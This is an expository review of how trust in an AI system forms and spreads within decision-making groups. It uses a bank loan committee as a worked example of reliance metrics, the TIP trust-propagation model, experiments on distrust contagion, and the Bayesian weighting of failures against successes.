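# Trust in an AI system within a decision-making group

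## What it means for a group to trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system within a decision-making group is the willingness of the members of a committee, panel or team to depend on the system's output when they cannot be sure it is right. A person working alone forms that willingness from the system's record and any reasons shown for its output. Members of a group also influence one another. They may voice doubts, defer to whoever seems to know the system best or go along with a majority, and they must settle on one decision. Some experiments have found that groups follow AI recommendations more than individuals do.

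*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of people teamed with AI and found that trust was the second most examined topic, after performance. But much of the work on trust concerns one person and one system, and *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes a lack of studies on teams of more than two.

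One example is a bank's loan committee with three members: a credit analyst who reads the applicants' files, a data scientist who understands the prediction model, and a chair who answers to the bank for every loan. The model predicts whether an applicant will repay or default. It also lists the factors behind the prediction and gives each a weight. For instance, a short employment history may count towards default and low debt against it. The committee may accept or reject the prediction.

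### Trust, reliance and reliability

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Most researchers start from this definition, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, uses it too. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter. If a bank's loan committee could look up whether an applicant will repay, it would have no need to trust anything, and if a bad loan cost the bank nothing, trusting would carry no risk.

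Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements on a scale. Reliance is behaviour. The committee relies on the model when it acts on the output, and researchers usually measure this by the share of final decisions that match the output. Reliability is how often the system's output is right on a given kind of case. Members have calibrated trust when their trust rises and falls with that reliability. Members who trust the model too much tend to use it on cases it handles badly, and those who trust it too little leave it unused on cases it handles well.

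Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. Someone may give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with them, and someone else may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Using behaviour as a measure of trust is just as common as using trust ratings as a measure of reliance. Tielman and colleagues advise that a study that defines trust as an attitude should not measure only behaviour.

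### Ten loan files

Suppose the committee tests itself on ten old loans. The bank granted all ten, so it knows whether each was repaid, which it couldn't know for refused applications. For each loan, the committee records a first view, sees the model's output, and then decides. Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used this kind of sequence.

| File | Applicant | First view | Model | Final decision | Outcome |
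|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salaried | Repay | Repay | Repay | Repaid |
| 2 | Salaried | Repay | Repay | Repay | Repaid |
| 3 | Self-employed | Default | Default | Default | Defaulted |
| 4 | Salaried | Repay | Default | Default | Defaulted |
| 5 | Salaried | Default | Repay | Repay | Repaid |
| 6 | Salaried | Repay | Default | Repay | Defaulted |
| 7 | Salaried | Default | Repay | Default | Repaid |
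| 8 | Self-employed | Repay | Default | Default | Repaid |
| 9 | Self-employed | Default | Repay | Default | Defaulted |
| 10 | Self-employed | Repay | Repay | Repay | Defaulted |

The model is right on files 1 to 7 and wrong on files 8 to 10. The common measures come out as follows.

- Agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the output: 7/10 (all but files 6, 7 and 9).
- Switch fraction, the share of decisions that the committee changed after seeing the output: 3/10 (files 4, 5 and 8).
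- Over-reliance, following the output when it is wrong: 2 of 3 wrong outputs (files 8 and 10).
- Under-reliance, rejecting the output when it is right: 2 of 7 right outputs (files 6 and 7).

In file 10, the committee followed a wrong output, but it already held the same wrong view, so the model may have had no influence. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two stricter measures that exclude cases where the group and the model agreed from the start. Relative AI reliance is how often the committee switched to the model's answer when the committee started wrong and the model was right, which happened in 2 of 4 files. Relative self-reliance is how often the committee kept its own answer when it started right and the model was wrong, which happened in 1 of 2 files.

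In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise the deeper objection that scoring each decision by its outcome can produce contradictory diagnoses. In the ten files, the committee got five right by its first views and six with the model's help, while the model alone got seven right. The committee seems to rely on the model too little, because it gained from the model but would have gained more by simply copying it. But the rates suggest that it relies on the model too much, since it accepted 67% of the wrong outputs and rejected only 29% of the right ones.

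Their remedy is to count reliance only where the first view and the output differ:

γ = Pr(final decision = output | output ≠ first view)

They then compare this γ with that of a rational decision-maker, who knows how likely each side is to be right given everything visible in the file. The committee and the model differed on files 4 to 9, and the committee followed the model on three of those six, so its γ is 0.5. The γ it should have had depends on what the committee could see.

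Without the applicant column, nothing distinguishes the four disagreements in which the model is right from the two in which it is wrong. If the ten files are typical of thousands, the best policy is then to follow the model every time (γ = 1), which gets seven files in ten right. The committee relied on the model too little and got one fewer file right, a shortfall that Guo and colleagues call reliance loss.

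When the applicant column is visible, the diagnosis and the remedy change, even though the decisions are the same. The model was right on all six salaried applicants and on one of the four self-employed. A decision-maker who knew this would follow the model for salaried applicants and the first view for the self-employed, giving a γ of 4/6 and nine files right. File 10 would still be wrong, because both the model and the first view were wrong on it. At the committee's γ of 3/6, the best possible score would be eight. The committee fell three files short of the best attainable result, one because it relied on the model too seldom and two because it relied on it in the wrong places, the latter being discrimination loss. Telling the committee how accurate the model is overall would help with the first kind of loss and do little for the second.

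The applicant column also shows why an average is a poor target for calibration. A member whose trust matches the model's overall reliability of 70% trusts it too little on salaried applicants and far too much on self-employed applicants, where it was right in one file out of four. (Four files would be much too few to establish such a pattern in practice.) Calibration also doesn't always improve decisions. The National Academies point out that when a person and a system do well and badly on the same cases, calibrated trust makes no difference to the result. In file 10, for example, the decision would have been wrong no matter whom the group believed.

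All these measures assume a single first view, but a committee of three has three. Suppose that on file 4, two members first said "repay" and one said "default". If we count by majority, the committee switched to the model's answer, but if we count by person, two members switched and the third had agreed with the model all along. Researchers have to choose one way of counting, and the two can give different values of γ for the same meeting.

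### Three measurements that can disagree

A researcher who sits in on the loan committee can measure each member's trust in the model, the members' trust in one another, and how much the final decision relies on the model. These can easily differ, so the researcher can't infer one from another.

Suppose all three members rate their trust in the model at 2 out of 5. On a contested file, the analyst votes to refuse, the data scientist votes to grant, and the chair, persuaded by neither, abstains. Under the committee's standing rule, the model's output decides ties. If every contested file goes this way, the final decisions on those files all match the model's output, and anyone who read only the minutes would infer that the committee trusted the model a good deal. The reliance comes from the voting rule, which the bank could change without altering anyone's opinion of the model.

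Trust between colleagues can also make a group appear to trust a model. A chair who has no opinion about the model but thinks highly of the data scientist will vote in line with the model's prediction whenever the data scientist does. A group can also trust a model highly but rely on it little. For example, all three members might rate the model at 5, while a cap on lending to some industry forces them to refuse applicants who the model predicts will repay.

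Averaging trust ratings also hides disagreement within a group. A committee with ratings of 3, 3 and 3 has the same mean as one with ratings of 5, 3 and 1, but the first is lukewarm and the second has an enthusiast and an objector. The National Academies report that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust in it tends to split into a high cluster and a low one, and that predisposition to trust does not explain the split well. A committee could therefore look moderately trusting on average after the model's first conspicuous error, even if hardly any members hold a moderate view.

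Researchers guard against this with an index of agreement. In its simplest form it is

r = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the members' ratings and σ² is the variance that random answers would have, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give r = 1, and ratings of 4, 3 and 2 give 0.5. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 give −1, which researchers usually reset to zero. By convention a value above about 0.7 licenses an average.

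### Individuals, pairs and the team

Organisational psychologists treat team trust as having several levels. The individual level is each member's own outlook, including a general readiness to trust technology. The pairwise level is one member's trust in one other, whether a colleague or the system. The group level is a shared belief about the team as a whole. Even the three-person loan committee has twelve trust ratings, because each member has some degree of trust in the model, in each of two colleagues and in the committee. A panel of eight would have 72.

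Theory about trust in AI is most developed for pairs. The National Academies present a model of relational trust by Erin Chiou and John Lee in which one human and one automated agent meet repeatedly. The result of each exchange depends on what both of them do, and it affects how much the person trusts the agent in the next exchange. The National Academies say that this model does not address groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread through a network by reputation. They call for studies of larger units, including teams of three to eight.

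Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, extended the study of trust from two parties to three in a pair of experiments. The AI in them is a teammate, not an adviser, so they apply only indirectly to the loan committee. Students designed a fitness app together over text chat. Each role came with facts the others lacked, so a team had to pool its knowledge to choose the right features. In about half the teams, the researchers told everyone that the software developer was an AI system. The developer was actually another participant, who had taken a short tutorial on writing the way people expect a chatbot to write. Developers in the all-human teams took the same tutorial, so the teams differed only in whether the developer was labelled an AI.

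The first experiment had 247 two-member teams. Designers who believed that their partner was an AI judged it less trustworthy and, as a result, trusted it less (indirect effect −0.13, 95% interval from −0.26 to just below zero). The difference was in trust in the partner's competence and dependability, which averaged 3.95 out of 5 in human-AI pairs and 4.25 in human pairs. Emotional trust (3.40 against 3.51) and performance hardly differed. Trust in the team as a whole was 3.80 against 4.00, which was not a statistically significant difference.

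The second experiment had 106 three-member teams. In the human-AI condition, each team had two people and one supposed AI. Georganta and Ulfert found no indirect effect of team type on team trust through trust in individual members (−0.04, interval −0.12 to 0.01). In both kinds of team, people who trusted their individual teammates more also trusted the team more.

Based on this contrast, they suggest that organisations start by placing AI teammates in teams with at least two humans. The evidence for that advice is weak. No test compared the pairs with the trios directly, and the trio experiment had fewer than half as many teams, so it could more easily miss a small effect. The simple correlations do not support the advice either. The correlation between the AI label and perceived trustworthiness was 0.01 in the pairs, measured after the first round of work, and −0.17 in the trios, measured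 after the introductions. The trio figure was not statistically significant, but it gives little reason to think that a second human removes the wariness.

It is also unclear what the team-level score measured. Georganta and Ulfert averaged the ratings of the marketing expert and the designer, and the agreement index for team trust was high, at 0.88. But only about 11% of the variation in ratings was between teams, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two members of the same team agreed barely more than two people from different teams would have, because nearly everyone gave high ratings (the mean was 4.25 out of 5). Such agreement is weak evidence that the members of a particular team had come to share a belief.

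Neither experiment recorded whether people followed the supposed AI when it was wrong, so the results cover trust but not reliance. Because the team score combines two people's ratings, it cannot show whether the designer's opinion of the developer changed the marketing expert's opinion.

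## How trust in the system passes from one member to another

Two colleagues may trust a system equally because each has watched it work, or because one has adopted the other's opinion. To tell which, researchers have to record what each member has seen the system do and what each has heard about it from others.

Direct experience is what a member has seen first-hand of the system's successes and failures. Suppose the bank's credit analyst has used the loan model for two years and knows how many of its predictions came true. The chair joined last month and has not yet seen the outcome of any loan. Apart from a general readiness to trust technology, the chair can draw only on indirect experience, such as the analyst's remarks about the model and how she votes when its prediction differs from her own judgment. If the chair's trust rises because the analyst's is high, trust has propagated from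 the analyst to the chair.

Computer scientists studied this process in online marketplaces before anyone applied that work to teams. A buyer on a site such as eBay often has no history with a seller and must rely on other buyers' reports. Some reputation systems store one public score for each seller, while in others each buyer keeps a private score and shares it when asked. A committee is usually more like the second kind, because nobody holds an official score for the loan model and the chair has to ask other members.

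### Stated opinions and observed acts

The analyst can influence the chair's trust in the loan model by giving an opinion of it ("I'd trust it nine times out of ten") or by visibly relying on it. Her reliance may be more convincing, since she will share the blame if the loan goes bad, but it is also harder to interpret. She may have followed the model's output because the bank requires it, or because she had already reached the same conclusion, as the committee had in file 10.

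In an invented example, the chair thinks the analyst is equally likely to be an enthusiast, who follows the loan model in 90% of her disagreements with it, or a sceptic, who follows it in 30%. If the analyst's first view agrees with the output as often as the first view did in the ten loan files, which was in four of them, an enthusiast's final vote will match the output in 94% of files and a sceptic's in 58%. One matching vote should therefore raise the chair's probability that she is an enthusiast from 50% to only 62%. If the chair also knew that she had first disagreed with the output, the probability should rise to 75%. Members can therefore learn more from one another's votes if they state their first views before they see the output.

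There is some evidence that a user's trust in an AI system can depend on how other people interact with it, beyond any endorsement they give or any reputation it has. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* discusses such cases ("supradyadic" means involving more than a pair). They come from naturalistic research, which can show that this influence occurs but is poorly suited to measuring its size.

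### How one report changes trust

*Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how trust passes from one member to another through stated opinions, called trust inference and propagation (TIP). The model is designed for teams of several people and several robots, but nothing in its equations requires the system to be a robot.

TIP treats a member's trust as a number between 0 and 1 that varies somewhat from one rating to the next. The ratings follow a Beta distribution, a standard probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two positive numbers:

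trust ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β)

Here α is the member's accumulated good experience of the system and β is the accumulated bad experience. Their starting values represent what the member believed beforehand. A chair with α = 6 and β = 4 has a mean trust of 0.60, and a single rating would typically fall about 0.15 above or below that. With α = 60 and β = 40, the mean would be the same, but a rating would typically fall only 0.05 above or below it.

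After a round of direct experience, the two numbers grow:

α becomes α + s × p

β becomes β + f × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases in that round that the system got right. The weights s and f are how much success and failure count for this particular person. This half of TIP builds on earlier work by Guo and Yang, *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which estimated one person's trust from a robot's performance history so that researchers would not have to keep interrupting to ask. The equations can reproduce three patterns that researchers have observed in people who use automation repeatedly. Trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before. Failures can weigh more than successes, which happens when f is larger than s. And trust settles down over time, because each new round is small next to the experience already accumulated.

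TIP's new part is the update from a colleague's report. Let t be the member's own last rating of the system, T the colleague's rating, and w the member's trust in the colleague. If the colleague's rating is higher, the member gains good experience:

α becomes α + ŝ × w × (T − t)

If it is lower, the member gains bad experience:

β becomes β + f̂ × w × (t − T)

The gains ŝ and f̂ are how strongly the member responds to good and bad reports in general. A report has more effect the more it differs from what the member already thinks and the more the member trusts the colleague who gave it.

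Suppose the chair has α = 6 and β = 4 and last rated the loan model at 0.60. The analyst, whom the chair trusts at 0.8, reports a trust of 0.9 in the model, which is 0.3 above the chair's rating. If both gains are 2, the chair's α grows by 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the mean rises to 6.48/10.48, or about 0.62. The table shows the same calculation with one thing changed at a time.

| Chair's α and β | Analyst's report | Trust in analyst | Change | New mean |
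|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | α grows by 0.48 | 0.618 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | β grows by 0.48 | 0.573 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | α grows by 0.12 | 0.605 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | None | 0.600 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 | α grows by 0.48 | 0.602 |

These changes are small. If success and failure also had weights of 2, the mean would rise from 0.60 to 0.65 after a single round in which the chair saw the loan model get nine cases in ten right. Hearing the analyst's 0.9 raises it by only slightly more than a third as much.

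The bad report changes the chair's trust more than the good one does (0.027 against 0.018), although the gap and the gain are the same. The chair has had less bad experience than good, so adding the same amount to the bad experience changes the proportions more. For someone whose trust started below 0.5, the good report would have the larger effect. TIP can also make distrust spread faster than trust by giving a person a larger gain for bad reports than for good ones.

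The fourth row is harder to defend. The analyst has two years of experience and has reached exactly the same figure as the chair. That ought to make the chair more confident in the figure, but TIP leaves α and β unchanged, so the next bad report will shift the chair's trust as far as it would have before. TIP also has the opposite fault, because a colleague who keeps repeating the same 0.9 adds to α each time, even if she has seen nothing new.

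### Where repeated exchange leads

Guo, Yang and Shi also proved that if two people go on exchanging ratings of the same system indefinitely, each person's trust in the system settles at a fixed value, regardless of where it started. In their proof, the two take turns working with the system, and after every interaction, whoever worked with it tells the other their current trust in it. The proof assumes that the system's reliability and each person's trust in the other stay constant.

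The simplest case is the one in which only one of the two ever works with the system. If its reliability is r, that person's trust settles at

s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

and the listener's trust settles at the same value. The loan model was right on seven files in ten, so r = 0.7. An analyst who gives success and failure equal weight ends up at 0.70. An analyst who counts each failure twice ends up at about 0.54, and takes a chair with no direct experience down to 0.54 as well. The two then agree completely on a figure well below the loan model's reliability.

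When both people have direct experience, their trust levels generally do not end up equal. Suppose the data scientist weighs success and failure equally while the analyst counts failures twice. Without communication, their trust would settle at 0.70 and 0.54. If they instead alternate files and exchange ratings, with a trust in each other of 0.8, a gain of 2 for reports and a weight of 1 for success, the data scientist's trust settles at about 0.64 and the analyst's at about 0.57. The gap between them shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.06, but only the analyst moves closer to the loan model's true reliability, while the data scientist moves further from it.

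Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, dispute the general view that team members' trust converges. They point out that the studies behind this view typically lasted hours or days, whereas a crew on a deep-space mission would work with the same automation for far longer. They built an agent-based model, which simulates individuals who interact partly at random, and included conversations, turn-taking and each individual's own experience of the automation. The simulated members' trust did not converge, which they report is consistent with data from human subjects. They call this behaviour contingent, meaning that small disturbances can lead a team to quite different endpoints.

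TIP allows two members to settle at different values, as the analyst and the data scientist did. It also implies that early accidents have lasting effects, whereas in Renata and Lee's proof those effects disappear. The proof assumes that the members' trust in each other and the system's reliability stay constant. If a quarrel about one bad loan lowered the data scientist's and the analyst's trust in each other to zero, for example, they would stop influencing each other and their trust in the system would drift back towards 0.70 and 0.54. If a bank replaced its loan model every year, the reliability would keep changing. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that differences in trust within a standing committee will disappear if the members just keep talking.

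### The drone experiment

Guo, Yang and Shi tested TIP on 15 pairs of people, who were told not to interact with each other beforehand. Each person sat at a separate computer and looked for threats with the help of one of two simulated drones. Drone A was right 90% of the time and drone B 60%. There were 15 sessions of ten locations each, and the drones were randomly reassigned between sessions. At each location, the person saw four views, any of which might contain a figure that looked like a combatant, and had three seconds to click "Danger" or "Clear". The drone highlighted any view where it detected a threat, but the person made the final choice, so the drone was an adviser in the same sense as the loan model.

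After each session, each participant saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made, then rated their trust in that drone. A server sent their partner the rating but not the drone's score. The partner, who had just worked with the other drone, then updated their own trust in the rated drone. Finally, each participant rated their trust in their partner, based on how accurately the partner seemed to rate the drones. Each participant could earn a bonus of up to $10 based on the pair's average accuracy, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

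Average trust in drone A rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and average trust in drone B fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Both final figures are below the drones' accuracy. In the formula for long-run trust, both correspond to people who weigh a failure about 1.8 times as heavily as a success. This estimate is rough because 15 sessions are not the long run and a trust rating of 0.83 need not mean an expected accuracy of 83%. Still, the ratios are strikingly similar for two drones of such different quality.

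The evidence for propagation is that partners' trust ratings ended up closer together than those of people from different pairs. At the start, partners' ratings of the same drone differed by 0.27 on average, about as much as the ratings of people from different pairs. At the end, partners' ratings differed by 0.06 for drone A and 0.07 for drone B, while those of people from different pairs differed by 0.11 and 0.22. If participants had relied only on their own experience, partners' ratings should have been no closer than anyone else's.

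The design made some of this agreement almost inevitable. In every session, one partner rated each drone right after seeing the other partner's rating on the screen, with an instruction to update "based on your interaction experience and the other player's rating". People who simply moved their rating towards their partner's would have produced the same small gaps. The experiment had no group that worked without exchanging ratings, and Guo, Yang and Shi did not report whether a good rating from a partner made people follow the drone more often. The experiment is good evidence that people use a colleague's rating when they are shown it and asked to take it into account, but weaker evidence that their own opinion of the drone changed in a lasting way.

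TIP also fitted the ratings better than simpler models did. The table gives the typical distance between a participant's rating and the fitted value (the root-mean-square error), on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

| Model | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| TIP | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Indirect experience only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

The model with direct experience alone does better than the one with indirect experience alone, which suggests that participants relied mainly on what they had seen for themselves. TIP's lead over the direct-only model is harder to interpret because TIP has more adjustable numbers. For each person and drone, it has six (the starting α and β, the two direct weights and the two gains for reports) and only 16 ratings to fit, while the direct-only model has four. Two extra adjustable numbers will nearly always improve the fit, even if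 they correspond to nothing real.

TIP's extra parameters probably do not explain its whole improvement. In linear regression, statisticians correct for extra parameters by penalising a model for each number it fits. With this correction, TIP's error for drone A becomes 0.072 against 0.098, and its advantage falls from 33% to 27%. For drone B, its error becomes 0.104 against 0.124, and its advantage falls from 23% to 16%. These figures are approximate because TIP is not a linear regression.

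A better check is to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model. When Guo, Yang and Shi fitted TIP to the first nine ratings and predicted the last seven, the errors were 0.052 and 0.077, about as small as before. But they did not report these errors for the direct-only model, and trust had become fairly stable by the later sessions, which made it easier to predict. The test also provides little evidence about propagation, because for the predicted sessions TIP used the drones' actual performance but reused the partner's last known rating in place of new reports.

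### From drones to a committee

Guo, Yang and Shi state that TIP assumes people express their trust as a single number, share it honestly, and base it mainly on how well the system performs. Each assumption is easier to meet in their experiment than in a loan committee.

Reporting trust as a single number causes the most trouble when a system is better at some cases than others, as the loan model is better at salaried applicants than at self-employed ones. An analyst who handles salaried applicants could honestly report a trust of 0.9 and be well calibrated on the cases she knows, but that figure would be far too high if the chair applied it to a self-employed applicant. A report such as "very good on salaried applicants, and I've hardly seen it on anyone else" would avoid the mistake, but TIP cannot represent the second half of it.

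People in a bank are also less certain to be honest than the participants in the experiment, who shared a bonus. Guo, Yang and Shi expect quick agreement to be less likely where people have a motive to cheat. A data scientist who built the loan model may want the committee to use it, and an analyst who fears for her job may want the opposite. Members may also care mainly about something other than performance. One of them may accept that the loan model is accurate and still distrust it because it came from a vendor with a stake in the bank's lending.

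The experiment required both partners to send a rating after every session. In a meeting, members choose whether to speak, and those with strong views may be more likely to do so. If the two members with moderate views stay quiet and the enthusiast speaks, the others receive one report of 0.9 instead of a fair sample of opinion. Even if the committee updated its trust from that report exactly as TIP describes, it would end up trusting the system too much.

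### How much trust in the colleague matters

In TIP, the effect of a report is proportional to the listener's trust in the person who gives it. A chair whose trust in the analyst is 0.8 gains four times as much experience from the report as one whose trust is 0.2. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to this prediction, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. The 64 participants did a threat-detection task much like the earlier one, over 15 sessions with two drones of differing reliability. The drones made suggestions, and the participants made the final decisions. Trust in the drones passed between partners in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, the amount of propagation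 did not differ significantly.

TIP predicts that friends should have influenced each other more, because trust in the partner multiplies the effect of a report, but the predicted difference is small. Suppose friends trust each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.7 (invented values), and the same chair as before hears a report of 0.9. The report raises mean trust from 0.600 to 0.620 if it comes from a friend and to 0.616 if it comes from a stranger. After five such reports, the two means would still differ by only about 0.013. With 32 pairs in total, and single ratings that scatter by as much as 0.15, an experiment could easily miss a difference that small. The finding is therefore weak evidence against TIP, though it does count against the idea that friendship greatly increases the spread of trust.

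*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies in which a human teammate's trust in an AI teammate strongly predicted the participant's own. This relationship disappeared when participants thought the human teammate was less trustworthy. The first study, an online experiment, measured how trustworthy people with work experience thought an AI without a body was. The second observed how people behaved towards an AI with a body, with incentives attached to their choices.

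The second study measured behaviour, which is closer to reliance than any of the drone ratings are. However, it was observational, so teammates may have behaved alike partly because they were reacting to the same AI. A shared reaction would not easily explain why the similarity disappeared among people who doubted their teammate, so influence is the more likely explanation. The AI in both studies was a teammate, and the size of the effect may differ for an adviser like the loan model.

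Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, found something similar by interviewing 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with AI. A human or AI teammate had spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate, and it could spread faster when its source seemed trustworthy. Interviews show what people believe influenced them, which may not be what actually did.

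These findings conflict less than they seem to, because friendship and trustworthiness are different. A friend may be loyal and good company without being especially good at judging drones. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* similarly distinguishes social trust from informational trust. In the original TIP experiment, participants rated their partner on one narrow skill, the ability to rate the drones accurately, and there is little reason for friendship to improve that skill.

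The comparisons may also cover different ranges of trust. Strangers who share a task have no special reason to doubt each other, so the friends and strangers may both have had enough trust to take a partner's report seriously. Some participants in *You, Me, and the AI* thought poorly of their teammate. Perhaps people need only moderate trust to take a colleague seriously, and more trust adds little. This would fit both results better than TIP's straight proportion does, although a study can also miss an effect that is too small to detect.

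An experiment could settle the matter by pairing people with either friends or strangers, with the same mix of good and poor records of judging the system in both groups. If TIP's interpretation of its weight is correct, the partner's record should change how far trust spreads, and friendship should make no difference once people know the record. If friends kept believing each other despite a poor record, friendship would be a separate influence on the spread of trust, and a committee of old colleagues would have more reason to worry about it than a committee of strangers.

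## How members discount the system or each other

One member's trust in an AI system does not always spread to the others. The analyst may speak well of the loan model without persuading the chair, because the chair discounts the model's output, the analyst's report about the model, or the analyst's own vote. To discount something is to give it less weight because its source seems less reliable.

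Suppose the model predicts that a self-employed applicant will default. The chair discounts the prediction because the model does badly on the self-employed. When the analyst says of the model that "it's nearly always right", the chair discounts her report because she mostly handles salaried applicants. The chair also discounts her vote to refuse, assuming that she followed the model and that counting her vote would therefore count the model's prediction twice.

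A researcher who saw only the chair's vote to grant couldn't tell whether the chair doubted the model's output, the analyst's report, or the analyst's vote, and the remedies differ. A chair who doubts the output needs to know how the model does on this kind of applicant. A chair who doubts the report needs to know what the analyst has seen the model do, and one who doubts her vote needs to know what she thought before she saw the output. Discounting the analyst's vote can also lead the chair to stop listening to her on questions that have nothing to do with the model.

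### Distrust spreads more easily than trust

In the interviews by Duan and colleagues, both trust and distrust spread between teammates. In a later laboratory experiment, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between two linked teams (*If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To*). The 40 participants worked in pairs of linked teams spread across the United States. Each team had two people and one AI teammate, and worked on simulated reconnaissance with a remotely piloted aircraft.

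Within a team, people came to trust or distrust the AI by working with it. Between teams, word of mouth influenced them more, especially when it conveyed distrust. One likely reason is that people in the other team had less experience with the AI to weigh against a bad report. For example, a loan committee that has used a model for two years can dismiss a complaint from another branch more easily than a committee that received the same model last week.

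The participants also trusted their own team more than the other team, and they trusted whoever was spreading trust or distrust more if that person was on their side. So it is a little surprising that talk from the other team had any effect. Perhaps listeners expect a team to defend its own AI, and so take a complaint about it as frank. The remark in the paper's title fits this explanation, since an outsider has little reason to trust an AI that the people who work with it don't trust.

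The experiment had only 40 participants. Each pair of teams had four places for people, so there were ten pairs if participants filled every place. Because people in the same pair influenced one another, which was the point of the study, the 40 participants provide much less evidence than 40 separate people would. The AI was also a teammate with its own role, rather than an adviser such as the loan model. The National Academies suggest that reputation and gossip may matter more for trust when an AI system has more autonomy, so word of mouth might have less effect on trust in an adviser.

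### When one machine's failure counts against another

Trust in the loan model can also fall without anyone discussing it. Suppose the bank's separate fraud detection program flags twenty honest customers, and the chair then trusts the loan model less. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, in which one machine's failure lowers a person's trust in other machines. Unlike social contagion, which needs two people but can involve a single machine, the pull-down effect can happen to someone who works alone.

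People differ in how far they generalise from one machine to another. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams*, found both assimilation, where trust in one agent moves towards trust in the others, and contrast, where a poor agent makes a good one look better. Assimilation was more common, but individuals varied a great deal. After the fraud program performed badly one morning, the chair might trust the loan model less while the data scientist trusts it more.

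Generalising in this way is sometimes sensible. The fraud program's errors are evidence against the loan model if one vendor trained both on the same faulty customer records, but they are very weak evidence if the two share nothing except that both are software.

The linked-team experiment may have mixed the two effects, because each team had its own AI. A participant who doubted their own AI after hearing that the other team's was unreliable would have both accepted a colleague's judgment and generalized it from one system to another. An experiment could separate the effects by having some people hear a complaint about the system they use, while others watch a different system fail without discussing it.

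Members may also forgive a colleague more readily than a machine. In Chung and Yang's *Should I Rely on You or the AI?* (2026), people led teams of humans and AI agents. Their trust in the humans stayed stable, but their trust in the agents fell when the agents had low ability or low integrity, and low integrity reduced it more. The leaders gave humans a baseline of trust because humans can adapt, and judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. If leaders in a bank think the same way, suspecting that the vendor tuned the loan model in its own interest could reduce their trust in the model more than a run of wrong predictions would.

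### Whether a failure deserves more weight than a success

When a system is usually right, a failure is stronger evidence about its quality than a success is, so members who let one failure outweigh many successes are not necessarily biased.

Suppose the chair knows that the loan model is either 95% or 70% accurate and thinks both equally likely. A correct prediction is slightly more probable from the better model, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by

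0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36

A wrong prediction is much more probable from the worse model, so it multiplies the same odds by

0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6

After one success, the chair's probability that the model is the better one should rise from 50% to 58%, and after one failure it should fall from 50% to 14%. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.36, and each failure divides them by about 6. It therefore takes about six successes to undo a failure, since 1.36 to the sixth power is a little over 6.

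The number of successes needed to offset one failure depends on which accuracy rates the chair considers possible. If the system is either 95% or 90% accurate, one failure halves the odds that it is the more accurate of the two, but a success raises those odds so little that it takes about 13 to offset the failure. If the possible rates are 60% and 40%, one success exactly offsets one failure. If the system is usually wrong, successes are rarer than failures and should carry more weight.

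Reacting strongly to failures does not make the chair too pessimistic in the long run, provided the chair counts every case. A model that is 95% accurate averages 19 successes per failure, far more than the six needed to offset one, while a model that is 70% accurate averages only a little over two. The odds therefore tend to rise for the first model and fall for the second, as they should.

A sharp drop in trust after an error is therefore poor evidence of bias. A better sign is trust that settles below the system's reliability after many cases, as it seemed to do among the drone operators.

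A bank may lose far more by making a bad loan than by refusing a good one. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence before lending, but not a reason to underestimate the model's accuracy.

### Hearsay without a denominator

The calculation above assumes that the chair sees an unselected run of cases, but colleagues choose which cases to mention. They are probably more likely to mention a failure than a success, because a wrong prediction that cost the bank money makes a better story than a correct one. Suppose the model is 95% accurate and the analyst reports four in five failures but only one in twenty successes. After 100 cases, the chair will have heard of about four failures and five successes. A chair who took these reports at face value would conclude that the model is right only slightly more than half the time.

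Even one story can mislead if the chair doesn't know how many cases it came from. Suppose the analyst says only that she has seen the model fail, and would have said so whether it failed once or many times. How much this should change the chair's opinion of the model depends on how many cases the analyst has seen.

| Cases the analyst has seen | Chance of at least one failure if the model is 95% accurate | Same chance if it is 70% accurate | Her remark should divide the odds of the better model by |
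|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |

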